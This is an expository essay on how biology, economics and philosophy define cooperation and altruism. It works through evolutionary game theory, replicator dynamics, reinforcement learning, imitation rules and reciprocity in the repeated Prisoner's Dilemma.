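Philosophers of action often use a more demanding notion of cooperation. In Michael Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity, two people who paint a house together each intend that they paint it together. They adjust to what the other is doing and are prepared to help if the other has trouble. If Tucker's two prisoners each stay silent out of a private dislike of informing, they do none of this, although a game theorist would record mutual cooperation. Two singers performing a duet cooperate in Bratman's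 sense, even if neither could gain by stopping and there is no dilemma.

### Outcomes and motives

"Altruism" has a similar range of meanings. Clavien and Chapuisat distinguish four:

- **Psychological altruism:** the action results only from motives directed at the welfare of others.
- **Reproductive altruism:** the behaviour raises the fitness of others and permanently lowers the actor's own. This is the same as biological altruism.
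- **Behavioural altruism:** the behaviour brings others a benefit of any kind at some cost to the actor, who has no foreseeable way to recover it.
- **Preference altruism:** the action results from a preference for improving the welfare of others at some cost to oneself, whatever lies behind that preference.

A woman who avoids luxuries and gives the money she saves to charity shows preference altruism. The charity receives the same amount whatever her motive, but if she gives because she enjoys feeling generous or hopes to enter Paradise, she does not show psychological altruism, because she is ultimately pursuing something for herself.

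Good outcomes can also come from motives that are not kind. In some experiments, people pay to punish a player who has been unfair, although they cannot gain from it later. Clavien and Chapuisat count this as behavioural altruism, but the punishers mostly seem to want revenge, which rules out psychological altruism.

Researchers sometimes switch between these meanings without noticing. Clavien and Chapuisat quote a 2003 article in which the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher adopt a purely behavioural definition of altruism and then, on the same page, write about people's "altruistic motives". Measuring only what people give away does not establish their motives for giving.

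### Four test cases

The table below classifies four cases using the biological definitions of West and colleagues, the game theorist's use of "cooperate", and Clavien and Chapuisat's behavioural altruism.

| Case | Cooperation in biology | Biological altruism | Cooperation as a move | Behavioural altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move in tit for tat | Yes, if the rule evolved because help brings help in return | No | Yes | No |
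| Worker bee | Yes | Yes, on the usual view | Yes, if a model treats helping as a move | Yes |
| Anonymous donor in a one-shot game | Depends on why such giving evolved | Depends on lifetime effects | Yes | Yes |
| Microbe whose waste feeds a neighbour | Only if selection favoured the output because it helps the neighbour | No | Not in a dilemma, since release costs nothing | No |

*Tit for tat*, the rule that won Axelrod's tournaments, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's previous move. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who follows it gives up 1 in the first round without knowing whether the partner will return the help. If the partner follows the same rule, each player gains 2 a round, or 20 over ten rounds. A player who always defects against tit for tat gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

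Biologists who use the lifetime definition therefore classify the first move as mutual benefit. A player who meets a defector loses 1, but fitness is an expected value, so one such loss does not make the behaviour altruistic if the player gains on average. The move is not behavioural altruism either, because the player can foresee a return. A person might still make the move out of pure concern for the partner, and a psychologist would then call it altruism.

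Robert Trivers nevertheless called this exchange of help "reciprocal altruism". In 1971 he defined altruism as behaviour that is "apparently detrimental" to the actor and benefits an organism that is not a close relative. West and colleagues reply that such behaviour could evolve only if the cost were temporary and a larger gain followed, which would make it mutual benefit. Hamilton also thought the name was wrong, and he and Axelrod used "reciprocal cooperation" instead. West and colleagues prefer "reciprocity", though they expect "reciprocal altruism" to remain in use.

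Trivers's term fits a single act. In a 1985 book he wrote that two individuals "trade altruistic acts", and each act does leave the helper worse off at the time. The lifetime definition applies to the whole pattern of giving and receiving. Trivers and his critics agree that reciprocators gain in the end, so they disagree only about the word. The term can still mislead. West and colleagues suspect that it encouraged people to treat reciprocity and help for relatives as the two main explanations of altruism, when reciprocity is only one of many ways helpers can gain offspring of their own.

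Biologists treat the worker bee as a standard example of both cooperation and altruism. Most honeybee workers never reproduce, and they spend their lives rearing and defending the queen's offspring. Hamilton explained how such behaviour can evolve through its benefits to relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. His explanation does not depend on what the bees may be thinking, so it is not evidence of psychological altruism.

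The workers may be partly forced to help, though. Honeybee workers remove other workers' eggs. Foster argues that if help arose purely through enforcement, it would be an adaptation of the enforcers and probably should not count as altruism. He reproduces a comparison of honeybees with nine wasp species, which suggests that enforcement only partly explains why workers help. In colonies that have lost their queen, workers compete to lay eggs, but a smaller share of them do so in species whose workers are more closely related. Many workers in these species refrain from reproducing.

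Halperin and Levy, in *What, If Anything, is Biological Altruism?*, raise the more basic objection that Hamilton's table requires a biologist to decide who the actor is. When a worker loses offspring and the queen gains them, this is altruism if the worker is the actor but selfishness if the queen is. In some ant species, chemical signals from the queen or other workers keep workers sterile. In others, temperature or food early in life prevents workers from developing working ovaries.

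Halperin and Levy compare the workers with a katydid, a type of cricket, that carries a parasitic hairworm. The infected katydid jumps into a pond and drowns, and the worm emerges to reproduce in the water. The katydid loses and the worm gains, yet biologists call the worm selfish, not the katydid altruistic. Halperin and Levy reject the objection that a sterile worker, unlike the katydid, helps to spread her own genes through her relatives. They answer that crediting the worker with the effects of her sterility already assumes that she is the actor. They argue that measuring who gains and who loses cannot by itself identify an altruist, though they do not dispute the measurements.

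A donor in a laboratory gives up 1 dollar so that a stranger receives 3. The two will never meet again, and nobody will know who gave the money. An economist can call this both cooperation and behavioural altruism. To call it psychological altruism, a researcher would have to rule out motives such as the pleasure of giving, which is hard because people may not be aware of all their motives.

A biologist needs evidence about the donor's lifetime fitness. Clavien and Chapuisat note that money is a poor measure of fitness, especially given current birth rates in rich societies. The experiment also covers only a short part of the donor's life. Generous people may make friends and receive more help outside the laboratory, so a disposition to give may increase their lifetime fitness even if this gift does not. West and colleagues argue that people cooperate in one-shot games because their behaviour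 evolved in conditions where cooperation usually benefited the cooperator. If so, the donation is a side effect of a disposition that is mutually beneficial in ordinary life.

The *microbe* comes from an example in West and colleagues' paper, in which two species of bacteria each feed on a waste product of the other. Both benefit, but if each is only disposing of waste, neither is cooperating. Suppose that releasing the waste raises a microbe's own fitness by 1 and its neighbour's by 3. If both release it, each gains 4. If only one does, that microbe gains 1 and the other gains 3. Releasing waste is therefore better whatever the neighbour does, so the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if a modeller labels releasing waste "cooperate".

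A species might also evolve to produce more waste because this feeds its neighbour, which then produces more waste in return. West and colleagues would call this cooperation but not altruism, since both species gain. A biologist who measured only their present growth might see no difference between this case and simple waste disposal. Growing one species for many generations with and without the other could help show whether its output depends on the benefit to its neighbour.

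### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

David Sloan Wilson, an evolutionary biologist, measures altruism by comparing the actor with the other members of its group. In his terms, behaviour is *weakly altruistic* if it lowers an individual's fitness relative to theirs. West and colleagues use a simple example to show how this differs from Hamilton's altruism. Individuals live in pairs, and a cooperator pays a cost to produce a benefit three times as large, which the pair shares equally. If everyone starts with a fitness of 1 and the cost is 0.2, each member of the pair receives 0.3 from every act of cooperation:

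| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of a cooperator | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Fitness of a defector | 1.3 | 1.0 |

In a mixed pair, the cooperator has a fitness of 1.1 and the defector 1.3, so cooperation is weakly altruistic. But an individual does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, so West and colleagues call the behaviour mutually beneficial. The payoffs do not form a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the cooperator gains more fitness from its own act than it loses.

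Wilson defended pluralism in a 2008 reply to West and colleagues, arguing that equivalent frameworks can usefully coexist because each may provide insights that the others do not. His comparison within groups shows that cooperators have fewer offspring than defectors in every mixed pair and can spread only because pairs with more cooperators produce more offspring. Hamilton's definition shows that an individual concerned only with its own reproduction would still cooperate here.

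If individuals pair up at random, both descriptions imply that cooperators will take over, so the disagreement about this example is about wording. Wilson is right that biologists can use either description. But West and colleagues have good reason to object to an unqualified use of "altruism", because the word leads readers to expect an explanation of why individuals give up offspring, and in this example no individual does. The larger dispute about group selection also involves other questions.

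The definition matters more when it is harder to see what a cooperator loses. In a 2000 model by the economist Herbert Gintis, individuals who cooperate and punish those who don't can help their whole group survive. Gintis called them altruistic. West and colleagues respond with a simpler model, a public goods game in which more productive groups are more likely to survive or reproduce. In a group of four, for example, each member starts with one unit of resources. If one member contributes her unit, it doubles to two, and all four share the result equally. She ends up with half a unit, while the others have one and a half each. In a group where nobody contributes, everyone keeps one unit.

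The cooperator has lost resources but may have gained fitness. Her group now has five units, of which she holds a tenth, while each member of a group of four defectors holds a quarter of their group's resources. West and colleagues calculate fitness by multiplying each individual's share by the success of its group, so she does better than the defectors if their group is less than 40 per cent as successful as hers. The resources form a social dilemma, but her fitness also depends on her group's survival. Evidence about early human groups would be needed to show whether one person's contribution made that much difference.

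Confusion about words can also lead researchers to make factual mistakes. In a 2005 book, Gintis and colleagues argued that experimental evidence of strong reciprocity, a willingness to reward cooperators and punish defectors at one's own expense, casts doubt on biologists' explanations of altruism. Clavien and Chapuisat object that evidence about people's motives cannot show why reproductive altruism evolved, and that money lost in a short experiment does not measure lifetime reproduction. The experiments are good evidence against the view that people care only about their own earnings. To test whether strong reciprocators are altruists in Hamilton's sense, researchers would need to know how strong reciprocity affects the number of children they have.

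## Why defection is predicted: reasoning, selection and learning

A rational player defects in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. This argument applies only to players who can compare the outcomes. Bacteria cannot, and people often copy others or repeat what worked before instead. Biologists, sociologists and physicists therefore start from an *update rule*, an assumption about how individuals change, copy or inherit their strategies. In a large population whose members meet at random, the usual update rules also lead to defection.

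### Evolutionarily stable strategies

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price tried to explain why animals of the same species seldom injure each other seriously when they fight. They looked for behaviour that would persist once nearly every member of a population had it, and called it an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). As Leimar and McNamara (2023) explain in *Game theory in biology*, this method identifies stable endpoints of evolution without following the genetic changes that lead to them.

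A strategy is an ESS if it meets two conditions against every alternative:

1. When nearly everyone plays the common strategy, an individual with the alternative does no better than the rest.
2. If the alternative does equally well, the common strategy does better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself.

The first condition defines a Nash equilibrium. The second covers an alternative strategy that has no disadvantage while it is rare. Such a strategy could become more common by chance, but its carriers would then start to meet each other and do worse than the rest of the population.

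Defection is the only ESS in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. A defector among defectors gets 0 and a rare cooperator gets −1, so defection meets the first condition and the second does not apply. A rare individual that cooperates only some of the time also gets less than the defectors, in proportion to how often it cooperates. Cooperation fails the first condition because a cooperator among cooperators gets 2 and a rare defector gets 3.

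The second condition matters in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, where P equals S. Physicists often set both to 0, with R = 1 and T slightly higher. A rare cooperator among defectors then gets 0, the same as defectors get against each other. But a defector who meets a cooperator gets T, while a cooperator who meets another cooperator gets only 1, so defection is still an ESS.

In the snowdrift game, neither move is an ESS on its own. With the payoffs given earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 0, S = 1), the ESS is to cooperate with probability one-third. Maynard Smith also interpreted such probabilities as shares of a population, in this case one-third cooperators and two-thirds defectors.

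### The replicator equation

The two conditions show that a few cooperators will die out among defectors, but not what happens when half the population cooperates, or how fast the population changes. To work out both, biologists use the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978.

Let x be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random to play the donation game. Everyone has the same chance x of meeting a cooperator and receiving b, so the expected payoffs are:

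- cooperators: bx − c
- defectors: bx
- population average: x(bx − c) + (1 − x)bx = bx − cx

A cooperator's payoff minus the average is (bx − c) − (bx − cx) = −c(1 − x). The equation multiplies this difference by the cooperators' present share:

rate of change of x = −c x(1 − x)

The benefit b cancels out because cooperators and defectors receive help equally often. Raising b from 3 to 300 would make both better off by the same amount. Only cooperators bear the cost of helping, so their share falls however valuable their help is.

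The equation implies that the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks at the constant rate c. If c = 1 and 90 per cent of the population cooperates, the ratio starts at 9 to 1. It reaches 1 to 1 after ln 9, or about 2.2, time units, and after another 2.2 only 10 per cent are cooperators. With b = 3, the average payoff falls from 1.8 to 1 and then to 0.2, even though selection always favours the type with the higher payoff. The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher proved that average fitness never declines in certain simpler models. His result does not apply here because an individual's fitness depends on what others do.

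With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rate is −x(1 − x)(1 + x). Cooperators disappear somewhat faster, but the endpoint is the same.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, list four assumptions behind the equation: the population is infinitely large, individuals meet at random, there are no mutations, and growth is proportional to the difference in payoffs. Tarnita and Traulsen's requirement that growth rates be equal without the game is a fifth. Roca and colleagues regard mutation as easy to add. Dropping the assumption of random meetings has much larger effects, and several explanations of cooperation depend on dropping it.

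### Reproduction, imitation and reinforcement

The derivation so far does not specify why a strategy with a higher payoff becomes more common. In biology, this happens because individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who inherit their strategy. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Models of Mechanisms*, points out that this reading leaves out sexual reproduction, among other things.

Imitation can also produce the equation. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996), people repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round, each person sees what one other person did and earned, and nobody remembers earlier rounds. The economist Karl Schlag looked for a copying rule that would never lower the expected payoff, whatever the odds. The best such rule is never to copy someone who earned less, and to copy someone who earned more with a probability proportional to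 the difference in earnings.

The more obvious rule of always copying whoever did better can spread the worse action. Suppose a safe action always yields 1, while a risky action yields 10 with a probability of 40 per cent and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4. When a safe player and a risky player see each other's results, the risky player has done worse 60 per cent of the time and switches, while the safe player switches only 40 per cent of the time. In a large population, the safe action therefore takes over despite its lower average payoff. If players instead copy a better result with a probability of one-tenth of the payoff gap, the safe player switches with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 per cent and the risky player with a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 per cent, so the risky action spreads.

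In the donation game, payoffs range from −1 to 3, so the probability of copying can be at most a quarter of the payoff gap. If x is the cooperators' share of the population, a randomly chosen person is a cooperator observing a defector with probability x(1 − x), and a defector observing a cooperator with the same probability. Defectors earn 1 more on average. The cooperators' share therefore changes by −x(1 − x)/4 a round, which is the replicator equation at a quarter of the speed. Schlag proves that this is a good approximation for a limited number of rounds if the population is large enough.

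The equation can also describe a single person who learns from experience. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) uses a learning rule from mathematical psychology in which a player becomes more likely to repeat a move the higher its payoff. Here the donation game's payoffs are rescaled to 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. After each round, the player's probability of repeating the move just made rises towards 100 per cent, and the payoff sets the fraction of the remaining distance it covers. If the player's probability of cooperating, p, is 50 per cent, and the player cooperates and gets 0.75, p rises three-quarters of the way to 100 per cent, reaching 87.5 per cent.

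The player cooperates with probability p and otherwise defects. On average, cooperating raises p by (1 − p) times its payoff, and defecting lowers p by p times its payoff, so the expected change in p is p(1 − p) times the payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting. Defecting pays 0.25 more whatever the partner does, so the expected change is −p(1 − p)/4. Börgers and Sarin showed that the learning process follows the replicator equation when the steps are very small and frequent.

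| | Reproduction | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What x or p measures | Share of organisms that cooperate | Share of people who cooperate | One person's probability of cooperating |
| What the payoff is | Offspring | Success that others can see and compare | Reward to the learner |
| Main assumptions | Offspring inherit the strategy; payoffs add to a common growth rate | People copy in proportion to the payoff gap; the population is large | Every payoff is a reward; steps are small |

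Grüne-Yanoff also discusses people who use past play to predict what others will do and then choose the best reply. With some randomness added, this process can follow similar paths at a different speed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply whatever these people predict.

### One equation or one mechanism?

Grüne-Yanoff, a philosopher of science, argues that these processes are different mechanisms and that the replicator equation is only a sketch that each field completes differently. He compares it to a paper glider, which can help explain how both birds and aeroplanes fly. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, while an aeroplane has separate parts for each, so the glider does not show that the two fly in the same way.

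He contrasts his position with that of the sociologist Renate Mayntz, who thinks that one abstract mechanism can operate in very different settings. Her examples of positive feedback include the spread of the QWERTY keyboard, the bankruptcy of a firm that has lost people's trust, and escalating violence between police and demonstrators. On this view, reproduction, imitation and reinforcement could all be cases of one process in which success leads to growth.

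Grüne-Yanoff replies that researchers have to ignore different facts to make the equation fit each process. He calls the result an "idealisation gap" and gives several examples:

- Learners have to recognise a strategy and connect it with its results. An organism can pass on a strategy without recognising anything.
- If payoffs are offspring, it is natural for growth to be proportional to them. For learners, a modeller has to choose a special rule to get this result, and other rules are just as plausible.
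- Learners can switch from a better strategy to a worse one by mistake. The models remove such mistakes by taking averages.
- Imitators have to compare their own payoffs with other people's. This is easy with offspring but a serious problem with utilities, which have no common unit.
- Models in which people learn what to expect of others may need an unrealistically long time to reach their predicted result.

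He illustrates the argument with a drawing from an 1892 German humour magazine that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The caption's question is which animals are most alike, and the answer is the rabbit and the duck. The joke works because one drawing can represent both animals even though they are not alike. People who see a duck overlook different inaccuracies in the drawing than people who see a rabbit.

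The donation game supports Grüne-Yanoff's argument, because the factor x(1 − x) in its equation, −c x(1 − x), has a different origin in each process. In reproduction, it arises because each type grows from its existing numbers and the shares must add up to one. In imitation, it is the chance that a person observes somebody of the other type. In reinforcement, it combines the chance of making a move with how much that chance can still rise.

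The factor −c has the same origin in all three processes, apart from a change of scale. Cooperating lowers the actor's payoff by c and does not make the actor any more likely to receive help. This explains why cooperation declines in each process, however large the benefit. The explanation is mathematical, but it also identifies a cause that the processes share, and it correctly predicts that cooperation could survive if cooperators received more help than defectors. Grüne-Yanoff's conclusion that the processes share little or no causal structure is therefore too strong for this game.

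The equation does not show which process is at work. If people imitate each other, hiding their earnings from one another would stop the spread of defection. It would make no difference to people who learn only from their own payoffs, or to bacteria. The equation also does not specify the unit of time. Cooperation might halve over two generations of organisms or within an afternoon in a laboratory, and predicting which requires knowing the process.

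### Learners who stumble into cooperation

In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache published a model in which players learn from disappointment as well as reward, and can end up cooperating permanently. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts repeated and extended this work in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2008).

Two players play the game repeatedly. Each has a probability of cooperating and an *aspiration level*, the payoff above which they are satisfied. Satisfied players become more likely to repeat their last move, and disappointed players become less likely to. Neither player considers what the other did or earned.

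In the main example, the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and both players aspire to 2. Suppose that each begins with a 50 per cent chance of cooperating and that the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, is 0.5. The first round then has these effects:

| First round | How the players react | New chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both are satisfied | 62.5% for both |
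| Both defect | Both are disappointed | 62.5% for both |
| One defects | The defector is satisfied and the cooperator disappointed | 25% for both |

Mutual defection makes both players more likely to cooperate, while one-sided defection makes both more likely to defect. On average, these effects balance when each player cooperates about 37 per cent of the time. But mutual cooperation satisfies both players, so a lucky run of it makes further cooperation more likely. Once each player's probability of cooperating reaches 90 per cent, there is about a 44 per cent chance that neither will ever defect again.

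The outcome depends heavily on how fast the players learn. Izquierdo and colleagues found that at a learning rate of 0.5, both players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At a rate of 1/16, their probability of cooperating was still near 37 per cent after more than two million rounds. They too would eventually have become almost certain to cooperate, but because they learned in such small steps, they needed an extremely unlikely run of luck to get there.

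Occasional mistakes can undo cooperation. If players make the wrong move once in a thousand rounds, fast learners soon return to cooperating, but players with a learning rate of 0.25 usually take much longer. Low aspirations can also lead to lasting defection. At an aspiration level of 0.5, mutual defection satisfies both players, as mutual cooperation does. Of the pairs who started with a 90 per cent chance of cooperating and made no mistakes, about 70 per cent settled on cooperation and 30 per cent on defection. With mistakes, the simulations suggest that only mutual defection lasts. A single defection can break up mutual cooperation, but a single act of cooperation between defectors disappoints the cooperator and rewards the defector, which makes both more likely to defect.

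Börgers and Sarin's model is the special case in which every payoff is satisfying, so players never turn away from mutual defection out of disappointment. Macy and Flache's result is consistent with the prediction of defection in the one-shot game, because it depends on the same two players meeting repeatedly. If partners changed every round, two players who happened to cooperate could not keep rewarding each other.

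Many people learn to cooperate in the repeated game. Izquierdo and colleagues report that learning models failed to reproduce this until Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, in 2001, let the simulated players learn whole strategies, such as tit for tat, instead of single moves. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, found that a model from the same family as Macy and Flache's approximately fits people's behaviour on networks. But slow learning does not always hinder cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that a low learning rate favours it among learners that remember the previous round and give weight to future rewards.

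### Copying with noise

Physicists usually assume that players copy each other, but not reliably. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998), players occupy the sites of a grid. The computer picks a player X and one of X's neighbours, Y, at random, and X copies Y's strategy with this probability:

1 / (1 + exp[−(payoff of Y − payoff of X)/τ])

The parameter τ sets the amount of noise, which Szabó and Tőke added "to permit irrational choices". If Y did better, X is more likely than not to copy Y, but X may also keep the worse strategy or copy a neighbour who did worse.

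| Y's payoff compared with X's | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 higher | Over 99.9% | 88% | 52% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 lower | Under 0.1% | 12% | 48% |

Physicists liken τ to temperature because they use the same formula for magnets. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom points up or down, and neighbouring atoms have less energy if they point the same way. The probability that an atom flips depends on the change in energy divided by the temperature. Atoms in a cold magnet nearly always move to the state with less energy, while those in a hot magnet flip almost at random. In the copying rule, a gain in payoff takes the place of a loss of energy.

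Unlike an atom in a warm magnet, which can always flip back, a player can only copy a strategy that a neighbour is using, so cooperation cannot return once the last cooperator has gone. The value of τ is meaningful only relative to the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving τ, whereas doubling a player's utilities makes no difference to an economist's analysis.

The choice of update rule often doesn't change the outcome when the population is large and well mixed. Suppose players use the physicists' rule to compare average payoffs in the donation game with c = 1, where defectors always average 1 more than cooperators. At τ = 0.5, a cooperator who looks at a defector has an 88 per cent chance of switching, and a defector who looks at a cooperator has a 12 per cent chance. If each player has one chance to copy per time unit, the share of cooperators falls from 90 to 50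 per cent in about 2.9 units. At τ = 10, where choices are noisier, this takes about 44 units. Noise slows the decline but never reverses it. Defection also takes over in any Prisoner's Dilemma if players compare the results of a single game and always copy whoever did better.

That last rule can change the outcome of a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 3, R = 5, P = 1, S = 0), cooperators earn 5x on average and defectors earn 1 + 2x, where x is the share of the population that cooperates. Under the replicator equation, cooperation therefore spreads if x is more than a third. If players instead compare the results of one game and copy whoever did better, a cooperator who met another cooperator has 5, more than any defector, and a cooperator who met a defector has 0, less than any defector. Cooperators thus come out ahead with probability x, and cooperation spreads only if x is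 more than half. If 40 per cent cooperate at the start, everyone ends up cooperating under the replicator equation but defecting under the copying rule.

Roca and colleagues conclude that details such as the timing of updates can change results qualitatively, which surprises physicists, who are used to treating them as unimportant. If individuals reproduce or copy others after very few games, chance differences in whom they met have a large effect, and defectors can sometimes take over even in games where cooperating is always the better move.

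On a grid, the update rule matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma too, because cooperators can survive in clusters. Szabó and Tőke set R at 1 and P and S at 0, and raised the temptation T until the cooperators disappeared. This happened at about 1.85 when the noise level τ was 0.1 and at about 1.66 when it was 0.5. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005) reports, however, that more noise can increase cooperation in some cases. How cooperators disappear depends much less on the rule. Szabó and Tőke found that near the critical temptation, the share of cooperators shrank as a power of the remaining distance to it, with an exponent of 0.56 at the lower noise level and 0.59 at the higher. Both are consistent with the value of about 0.58 for directed percolation, a model of spreading processes, and Szabó and Tőke expect similar behaviour under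 many other noisy update rules.

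## Reciprocity when the game is repeated

In a well-mixed population, cooperation declines because cooperators are no more likely than defectors to receive help. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can help those who have helped them and refuse those who have not.

### How future rounds can sustain cooperation

Suppose two players face the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the game continues after each round with probability δ. Both use *grim trigger*, Nash's strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting forever. If neither ever defects, each gets 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

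3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the game lasts two rounds on average and both choices give an expected total payoff of 6. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

The threat is credible because a player whose partner will defect forever can do no better than to defect too. Economists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* if the players would still want to follow their strategies after any sequence of moves, even one that includes a defection.

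The result depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round 100, defecting in that round has no later consequences, so both defect. Their choices in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, requires each player to be certain that the other is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1982 model by David Kreps and colleagues in which a rational player thinks the partner might be using tit for tat, and both can then cooperate until shortly before the end.

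Steady cooperation is only one of many equilibria. According to the *folk theorem*, if δ is high enough, the players can sustain any average payoffs that some pattern of play would produce, as long as each player gets more than they would from mutual defection. For example, Row might defect in every third round while Column always cooperates. Row averages 3.67 and Column only 2. Column accepts this if any other behaviour would lead to permanent mutual defection, which would give Column an average of only 1.

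The theorem shows that self-interested players can cooperate, but it does not predict that they will, because the repeated game has many equilibria. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called these equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". To predict what players will do, economists have to run experiments or add an assumption about how players settle on one equilibrium.

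### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod asked which strategies would earn the most against a variety of others. In his first tournament, each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won. The eight "nice" entries, which were never the first to defect, took the top eight places. Everyone who entered the second tournament knew the results of the first, but tit for tat won again.

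Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won on total points because it reached mutual cooperation with many partners. Axelrod credited its success to four properties: it never defected first, it answered defection at once, it forgave a partner who returned to cooperation, and it was easy to understand. He also simulated evolution by letting each program's share of the population grow with its score. After 1,000 generations, tit for tat was the most common program and was still growing faster than any other.

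Tit for tat requires a higher δ than grim trigger to be an equilibrium. Against either strategy, defecting forever is better than cooperating only if δ is below 1/2. But a player facing tit for tat can also defect once and then restore cooperation by cooperating while the partner retaliates. The player then gets 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Cooperating throughout is at least as good if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. In general, this threshold is (T − R)/(R − S). In the donation game, however, both thresholds equal c/b, or 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1, so biologists who use that game often give only one condition.

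Tit for tat is also not subgame perfect. Suppose two players use it and one defects by accident. If the other retaliates, they take turns exploiting each other, and the retaliator gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ²). Ignoring the defection yields 3/(1 − δ), which is more when δ is above 2/3. So when players are patient enough for tit for tat to sustain cooperation, they do better to ignore the defection than to retaliate as tit for tat requires.

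Later tournaments gave less support to tit for tat. It finished fourteenth out of 50 in the closest repetition of Axelrod's design, held for the twentieth anniversary of his book. A team from the University of Southampton won another of the anniversary tournaments by submitting more than half of the 223 entries. Its programs recognised one another by a code of opening moves, and most of them then let a chosen program exploit them. Such a team would not last under natural selection, because the exploited programs would die out.

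In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in all the settings they tried. Axelrod's results therefore show that a simple reciprocating rule can succeed among certain opponents, but not that it is the best rule in general.

### Evolutionary stability and mistakes

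Tit for tat does not meet the two conditions for an ESS, although Axelrod and Hamilton described it as evolutionarily stable. The table gives a player's expected total for three strategies when δ is 0.9, so a game lasts ten rounds on average.

| | Partner uses tit for tat | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
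| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

In a population that uses tit for tat, a player who always cooperates earns 30, the same as everyone else. Leimar and McNamara point out that tit for tat fails the second condition, because it earns no more against unconditional cooperators than they earn against each other. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become more common by chance. Once they make up more than 44 per cent of the population, a rare defector earns more than 30 on average and can spread.

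The table also shows how reciprocity can begin. A single player using tit for tat among defectors earns 9, while the defectors earn 10. But when two such players meet, they earn 30 each, so tit for tat spreads once its share of the population exceeds 1/17, or about 6 per cent.

No strategy for the repeated game is an ESS if every alternative is allowed. Any strategy has a variant that differs from it only after moves that neither would make, so selection cannot separate the two. The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak therefore used a weaker condition, that a small group of invaders cannot eliminate the original strategy. They found that for every level of cooperation, some strategy can meet this condition if δ is high enough, much as in the folk theorem. However, nice strategies that always retaliate can withstand unusually large invasions, approaching half the population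 as δ approaches one.

Mistakes change which strategies succeed. The table below shows two pairs of players after the first player in each pair defects by accident in round 2. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | Both use tit for tat | Both use win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

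After one player defects by mistake, two players using tit for tat take turns defecting until another mistake occurs, which may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, even if mistakes are rare. The average payoff is then (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25, instead of the 3 each player gets from mutual cooperation.

One remedy is to forgive some defections. Suppose a player always cooperates after cooperation and, with probability q, also after defection. If q is too high, the partner can exploit this. In a very long game, a partner who always defects averages 5q + (1 − q), which is more than 3 if q exceeds 1/2. A partner who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − q, so this pays if q exceeds 1/3. The highest safe level of forgiveness is therefore 1/3. Per Molander derived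 the general formula in 1985, and Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund later named the strategy *generous tit for tat*. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25 per cent for these payoffs, but the formula it prints yields a third.)

Nowak and Sigmund simulated the evolution of such strategies in 1992. Most of their populations ended in defection. But if a strategy very close to tit for tat was present at the start, it survived in small numbers until the defectors ran out of players to exploit. It then spread, and generous tit for tat replaced it.

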